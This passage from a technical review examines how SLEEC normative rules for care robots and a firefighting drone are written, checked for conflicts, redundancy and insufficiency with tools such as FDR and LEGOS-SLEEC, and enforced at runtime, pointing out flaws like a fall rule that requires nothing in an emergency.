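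The earlier comparison had found no conflict between Rule3 and Rule4. This is correct under the York definition, because the user might agree to another attempt within the minute, and the robot could then call support without breaking either rule. But the robot cannot make the user agree. Mirani and colleagues test for this kind of problem by checking whether a set of requirements is realizable.

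### A rule that requires nothing in an emergency

Rule3 has a problem of its own:

```
Rule3 when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
      unless not assentToSupportCalls
      unless emergency
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot must call support after a fall, and that it needs the user's assent only if there is no emergency. An English reader could easily take the last line that way, as an exception to the need for assent. The formal definition gives it another meaning. The last true defeater applies, and this one has no response, so the translation turns it into Skip:

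```
if emergency then Skip
else if not assentToSupportCalls then Skip
else SupportCalled within 60 seconds
```

In an emergency, the rule therefore requires nothing, even if the user is asking for help.

| User assents? | Emergency? | What the explanation requires | What the formal rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Call support | Call support within one minute |
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
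| Yes | Yes | Call support | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Call support | Nothing |

The paper does not mention this difference, but it explains that the drone's Rule4 requires nothing when the temperature is above 35 °C, which supports the formal reading. Calinescu and colleagues likewise write that a rule "does not apply at all" if its outermost true defeater has no response.

The repair is to repeat the response, as the curtain rule does in its last line:

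```
Rule3 when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
      unless not assentToSupportCalls
      unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
```

None of the York checks is likely to catch such a mistake. A rule that requires nothing in an emergency cannot conflict with another rule in that situation, and every design satisfies it there. The experts and researchers had looked for missed conflicts and redundancies, but a wrong rule can be free of both. The robot's design passed Rule3, but according to the paper's description, its decision to call support depends on the user's assent, with no mention of an emergency. If that description is complete, the design would leave a fallen user without help in an emergency unless the user assented, and checking it against the repaired rule would expose the fault.

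### How long the checks take

In 2023, Getir Yaman and colleagues checked the robot's nine rules in under 30 seconds and the drone's seven in under 70 seconds on an ordinary MacBook. They expected agents to need from several tens to a few hundred rules, and forecast that checking 100 to 200 would take no more than tens of minutes. The forecast was optimistic even under their own assumption that the number of checks grows with the square of the number of rules. Scaling the robot's 30 seconds that way gives about an hour for 100 rules and four hours for 200.

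In their 2025 study, Getir Yaman and colleagues timed the checks on sets of 5, 10, 15 and 21 robot rules, using a server with two processors and two terabytes of memory. They also repeated the checks with every deadline multiplied by two, four and eight.

| Deadlines | Longest total time for a set |
|---|---|
| As written | Up to 2,300 seconds (38 minutes) |
| Twice as long | Up to 5,517 seconds (92 minutes) |
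| Four times as long | Up to 19,123 seconds (over 5 hours) |
| Eight times as long | Up to 2,485 seconds, leaving out the 21-rule set |

With the longest deadlines, the redundancy check on the 21-rule set did not finish within the six-hour limit. Even with the original deadlines, checking a set of at most 21 rules took up to 38 minutes on a large server, so the forecast for 100 to 200 rules on a laptop now looks unrealistic. According to the 2025 paper, an agent is instead likely to have tens of rules rather than hundreds.

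Checking time depends partly on the number of pairs, but more on long deadlines. The tool skips pairs with no events in common, so the 21 rules produced only 49 pairs to check out of a possible 210. The measures can change at every tock, so a longer deadline gives FDR many more combinations to explore. Conflict checking remained fairly manageable, with time growing roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, but the time for redundancy checks grew exponentially, mainly because of pairs of rules with more measures and deadlines. Redundancy checks were also about 2 to 20 times slower than conflict checks, because FDR has to compare two processes instead of looking for a deadlock in one.

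Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest making each tock the largest unit of time that divides all the deadlines in a pair of rules. For the robot's Rule3 and Rule4, a tock could be a minute, so a two-minute wait would take two tocks instead of 120. This would help less with a pair that mixes very short and very long deadlines. One of the drone's rules allows 24 hours for a test, which is 86,400 tocks at one per second. The timing experiment used only the robot's rules. Engineers could also check different pairs at the same time on separate computers.

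Checking the designs took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds for the robot. These times depend mainly on how complicated the design is, and both designs were small. The researchers consider all the completed times acceptable for work done during development. That is reasonable for an occasional check, but 38 minutes is a long wait for experts who want to change a rule and see the result in the same meeting.

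## Checking a home-care robot's whole set of rules and enforcing it

The dressing robot's fall rule requires nothing in an emergency, and a check for conflicts and redundancies cannot find that mistake. Finding it requires comparing the rules with something else, such as a statement that a fallen user must be able to get help. Researchers in Toronto and York have developed a check that uses such statements, and Calinescu and colleagues illustrate it on a home-care robot called ALMI. Getir Yaman co-wrote much of the research behind their paper, though she is not an author of the paper itself.

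The ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) prototype runs on TIAGo, PAL Robotics' mobile robot with an arm, and supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish, and it calls for help after a fall or a smoke alarm. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

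Calinescu and colleagues take the robot through five stages: listing its capabilities, writing the rules, checking the rules, building them into the robot, and checking the robot against them. The 2022 process for writing rules is part of the second stage. Developers can return to an earlier stage, but if they cannot complete one, they should cancel the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

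### Three rules and two faults

The paper prints three of the robot's rules:

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MealTime | InformUser in at most 10 minutes | If userOccupied is true, RemindLater instead |
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | CallEmergencySupport in at most 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | CallEmergencySupport in at most 4 minutes | If humanAssents is false, no CallEmergencySupport for 4 minutes |

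R3 protects the user's autonomy. If someone on the floor does not agree to a call, the robot must not make one for four minutes.

This ban can block the call that R2 requires. Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. R2 requires a call by minute three, but R3 forbids one until minute four. The York check on pairs of rules finds this conflict.

R3 also has a fault that involves no other rule. An unconscious person cannot assent, so humanAssents is false and the robot must not call. After four minutes R3 allows a call but never requires one, so the person may get no help.

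Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults in one new version. They shorten the ban to a minute and apply it only to a user who is responsive. The new rule, R3', keeps R3's trigger and its four-minute deadline, but the defeater now reads:

```
    unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
    then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

With the new measure, userResponsive, the robot could also ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to check for a response.

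The repair works for an unresponsive user, but the explanation of the timing has problems. The printed R3 bans calls for four minutes, while the explanation describes a three-minute ban and a conflict whenever the alarm sounds within those three minutes. That condition is too broad whether the ban lasts three minutes or four, because the robot can sometimes wait for the ban to end and still meet R2's deadline. The explanation also covers only an alarm that follows the fall. The following results apply the printed rules to both orders of alarm and fall, for a responsive user who refuses help and a robot that has not yet called.

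| Length of the ban | When an alarm causes a conflict |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes, as in the printed R3 | From 2 minutes before the fall to 2 minutes after it |
| 3 minutes, as in the explanation | From 2 minutes before the fall to 1 minute after it |
| 1 minute, as in the repaired R3' | From 2 minutes to 1 minute before the fall |

So the repaired pair still conflicts. If the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the user falls, the robot has 30 seconds left to call under R2 at the time of the fall, but R3' forbids a call for the next 60. The robot could avoid the problem by calling as soon as it heard the alarm, but R2 allows it to wait. A shorter ban would make the conflict less common but wouldn't eliminate it, since the robot may have only a few seconds left to call when the user falls.

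A better repair would state which rule takes priority. With a new measure for smoke, R3' could end with another defeater:

```
    unless smokeDetected then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the robot would apply the rules, but the repaired rules do not include this priority. In the same description, the robot blocks calls after a fall "unless humanAssents holds", with no mention of userResponsive. Taken literally, that would bring back the fault with the unconscious user.

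### Checking the whole set at once

The tool that looks for faults like the second one is LEGOS-SLEEC. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, set out its method, and Getir Yaman is one of the authors. They translate rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about "every" and "some" object of a kind. Each occurrence of an event becomes an object with a time attached, so R2 becomes:

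```
for every SmokeDetectorAlarm a
there is a CallEmergencySupport c
such that a.time ≤ c.time ≤ a.time + 2 minutes
```

A solver then looks for a collection of events that makes all the formulas true. If it finds one, the tool shows it as a trace. If none exists, the solver produces a proof, which the tool uses to highlight the parts of the rules responsible for this result.

Because the formulas cover the whole set of rules, the tool can find problems that checking rules in pairs would miss. Feng and colleagues give an example with three rules about curtains. The first says that a request from a dressed user must lead to a signal, and the second says that the signal must lead to open curtains within 20 minutes. The third requires open curtains within 30 minutes of a dressed user's request, which is redundant given the first two rules together but not given either one alone.

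To check for more than conflicts and redundancies, people have to describe behaviour they want or fear. They write it as a "fact", which begins with "exists" and describes something that happens. A fact about unwanted behaviour is called a "concern".

- A set of rules is insufficient if some trace obeys every rule and still contains the concern.
- It is over-restrictive if no trace obeys every rule and also contains the behaviour that people want.

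For ALMI, a fact about wanted behaviour could read:

```
exists HumanOnFloor and (not humanAssents)
while CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

No trace satisfies both this and the original R3, so the rules are over-restrictive. They are also insufficient. Under R1, if the user is busy at mealtime, the robot issues RemindLater, but none of the three rules requires it to mention the meal again, so someone with memory problems could miss it. A concern that a busy user hears nothing for an hour would expose this gap, and a rule requiring InformUser within 30 minutes of RemindLater would close it.

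The meaning of that last repair depends on the tool used to check it. R1 gives RemindLater no deadline, so in tock-CSP the robot can put it off for ever. In the logic behind LEGOS-SLEEC, a missing deadline means zero, so RemindLater must happen at the same instant as MealTime. This logic also lets several events happen at once and restricts only those that a rule requires or forbids. The drone's RuleC and RuleD, which clash in tock-CSP, would therefore be compatible in it. A rule writer who uses both methods has to remember that the same rule can mean different things in each.

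### The 2024 study

Feng and colleagues tested the method on nine systems, including a self-driving car, a hospital triage robot, ALMI and the dressing robot. One group of them developed the method. The other, made up of an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, wrote 233 rules. For each system, the rule writers first reviewed their rules by hand, then went through the tool's results with the developers and decided which problems were genuine.

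| Problem | Genuine | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict whenever a rule applies | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

These figures add up to 68 genuine problems, although the paper's abstract gives 62. More than half were insufficiencies, which the York checks do not cover. In this study, 60% of the repairs added a rule, whereas the York experts ended up with fewer rules after their checks. Checking each system took less than a minute on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, while FDR took 38 minutes on a server to check a smaller set of rules.

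The study is good evidence that people overlook cases even after a careful review, but weaker evidence about how much the tool misses. The rule writers were co-authors, there was no comparison group, and the method does not cover every kind of situational conflict. The result also depends on which concerns and wanted behaviour people think of. For the 39 rules ALMI had in this study, the tool reported three conflicts, one genuine insufficiency and no over-restrictiveness.

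*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar fall rule for an assistive robot, which forbids an emergency call for ten minutes if the user does not assent. The paper defines a measure called userUnconscious, but none of its printed rules uses it. The tool cannot flag such a fall rule until somebody states that an unconscious user should get help.

Kolyakov and colleagues also shortened the tool's explanations. The old version listed the value of every measure at every moment. For one ALMI conflict, it listed 15 values, of which users needed three. The new version showed only those three. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried both versions, and all four worked faster with the new one. But each used the two versions on different systems, so some of the difference in speed may come from the problems rather than the explanations.

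### What language models add

A checker does not take account of what names mean, so it would accept a situation in which an unconscious user assents unless someone specifies that this is impossible. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, including Getir Yaman, 2024) uses GPT-4 to suggest such connections between the meanings of names. In its example, one rule mutes notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning. Logic alone finds no conflict between these rules, but GPT-4 identified that a muted device cannot deliver a warning.

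First, the model receives the names of all the events and measures, with a definition and example of each type of relation, and must give a reason before each verdict. A program then removes suggested relations that contradict one another. Finally, people accept or reject the remaining relations, and the checker uses the accepted ones together with the rules.

This could help with the naming problems in the York study. One type of relation defines two measures as equal, so userUnderDressed and userUndressed would be treated as the same measure. Another defines one event as including another, so a ban on SprayWater would also apply to InformBystanderAndSprayWater.

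For the nine systems from the earlier study, the model suggested 103 relations. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist reviewed them, and a majority accepted 53. The accepted relations exposed 13 new problems, including six conflicts that arose every time a rule applied. Although about half the suggestions were wrong, reviewing them took between 4 and 30 minutes per system, which is reasonable for finding six serious conflicts. Nine of the 13 problems came from the triage robot. The five relations accepted for ALMI revealed no new problems, and the model suggested no relations for the dressing robot.

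The same paper compares ways of writing rules. One group, working without guidance, wrote 19 rules for a health app, with no conflicts. Another group worked systematically through the capabilities of a robot for people with dementia, but without a checker, and wrote 57 rules with 24 conflicts. When the groups swapped systems and used the full method, they wrote 28 and 26 rules and resolved all the problems the tool found, but took at least twice as long. Because the groups were two small sets of co-authors working on different systems, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effects of the people and the task. Still, it suggests that thorough rule writing creates more conflicts than people can find by hand.

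*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, by Alex Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Radu Calinescu, gives a language model the more limited job of explaining in plain language the conflicts and redundancies that FDR finds. The explanations address the experts' complaint about raw lists of events and tocks. A poor explanation could still lead someone to make the wrong repair, but running FDR again would show whether the conflict was gone.

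### Applying the rules while the robot runs

A consistent set of rules still has to be enforced, and Calinescu and colleagues propose two measures for this in their fourth stage. Developers label training data with examples of obeying and breaking the rules, and a separate guardrail monitors the running robot and blocks forbidden actions. They report no experiment with the guardrails. For the fifth stage, they describe a design that lets ALMI keep fetching ingredients after the user falls. The conformance check finds a trace in which five minutes pass before the call, one minute more than R3 allows.

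*A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail of this kind, SLEEC@run.time. One component turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules. A second runs the rules as an executable model to determine what the robot must do, and a third turns that obligation into commands. Developers can load new rules without changing the robot's other software. The paper uses the firefighting drone as an illustration and reports no tests.

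In April 2026, De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals. Four academic experts had reviewed the rules. In 750 simulated cases with random conditions, the system chose the expected action every time. It added a delay of 76 milliseconds on average and at most 104, which is too short to matter much when a robot reminds someone to eat. In a separate test with artificial rules, the time to run the model grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

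The perfect score shows that the program follows the rules as its developers understand them, and they do not understand them quite as York does. They write that the last true exception takes priority, but their printed code considers an exception only if all the earlier ones are true, which is the reading of Troquard and colleagues. One of the nine rules shows the difference:

| Condition, in order | Action |
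|---|---|
| The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after 1 minute |
| Unless the patient did too few repetitions | Encourage the patient |
| Unless the robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask what the patient wants to do |
| Unless the exercises have caused physical problems | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

Suppose a patient completes every repetition and then has physical problems. Under York's reading, the robot alerts the nurse, but under the printed code it shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues intend the robot to try encouragement first and leave severe problems to its ordinary control software. Even so, a team that checked its rules with the York tool and then ran them on this system could get behaviour it had never checked.

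De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated this rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. Their prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce the deadlines in ALMI's rules. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) propose another way to run the rules, in which each exception switches on a different version of the robot's behaviour, but they report no test results.

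None of these runtime papers tests an agent driven by a language model. Calinescu and colleagues mention a telehealth chatbot as a possible application, but their worked example is the robot. The rules would probably be harder to apply to a language-model agent. On ALMI, CallEmergencySupport is a single capability that a guardrail can block. An agent that writes its own messages and commands could contact someone in many ways, and the guardrail would have to recognise each as the same event.

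### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

Calinescu and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection, quoting Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do "in every conceivable set of circumstances". Their repaired rule, R3', misses one case. Under the York definition, the robot reads the measures just after it finds the user on the floor. If the user refuses help and loses consciousness two minutes later, R3' does not require a call. LEGOS-SLEEC could find this gap if someone wrote a concern about it, but they would have to think of the case first.

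They accept that a complete set of rules can't be achieved and ask when a set is good enough. They want people to look for exceptions systematically, agree on which values take priority, and have formal criteria for when to stop. They also want agents that can adapt their rules to new users and places without losing the guarantees from earlier checks. All of this is future work, so rule writers still have no test for whether they have done enough.

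Runtime enforcement does not make up for missing rules. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete and define acceptable behaviour as a state in which no rule calls for action. They acknowledge that an incomplete set can leave the robot in an unacceptable state with no rule to correct it. SLEEC rules allow whatever they do not forbid, so in a case nobody foresaw, the user's safety depends on the robot's ordinary control software and on whether a person can step in.
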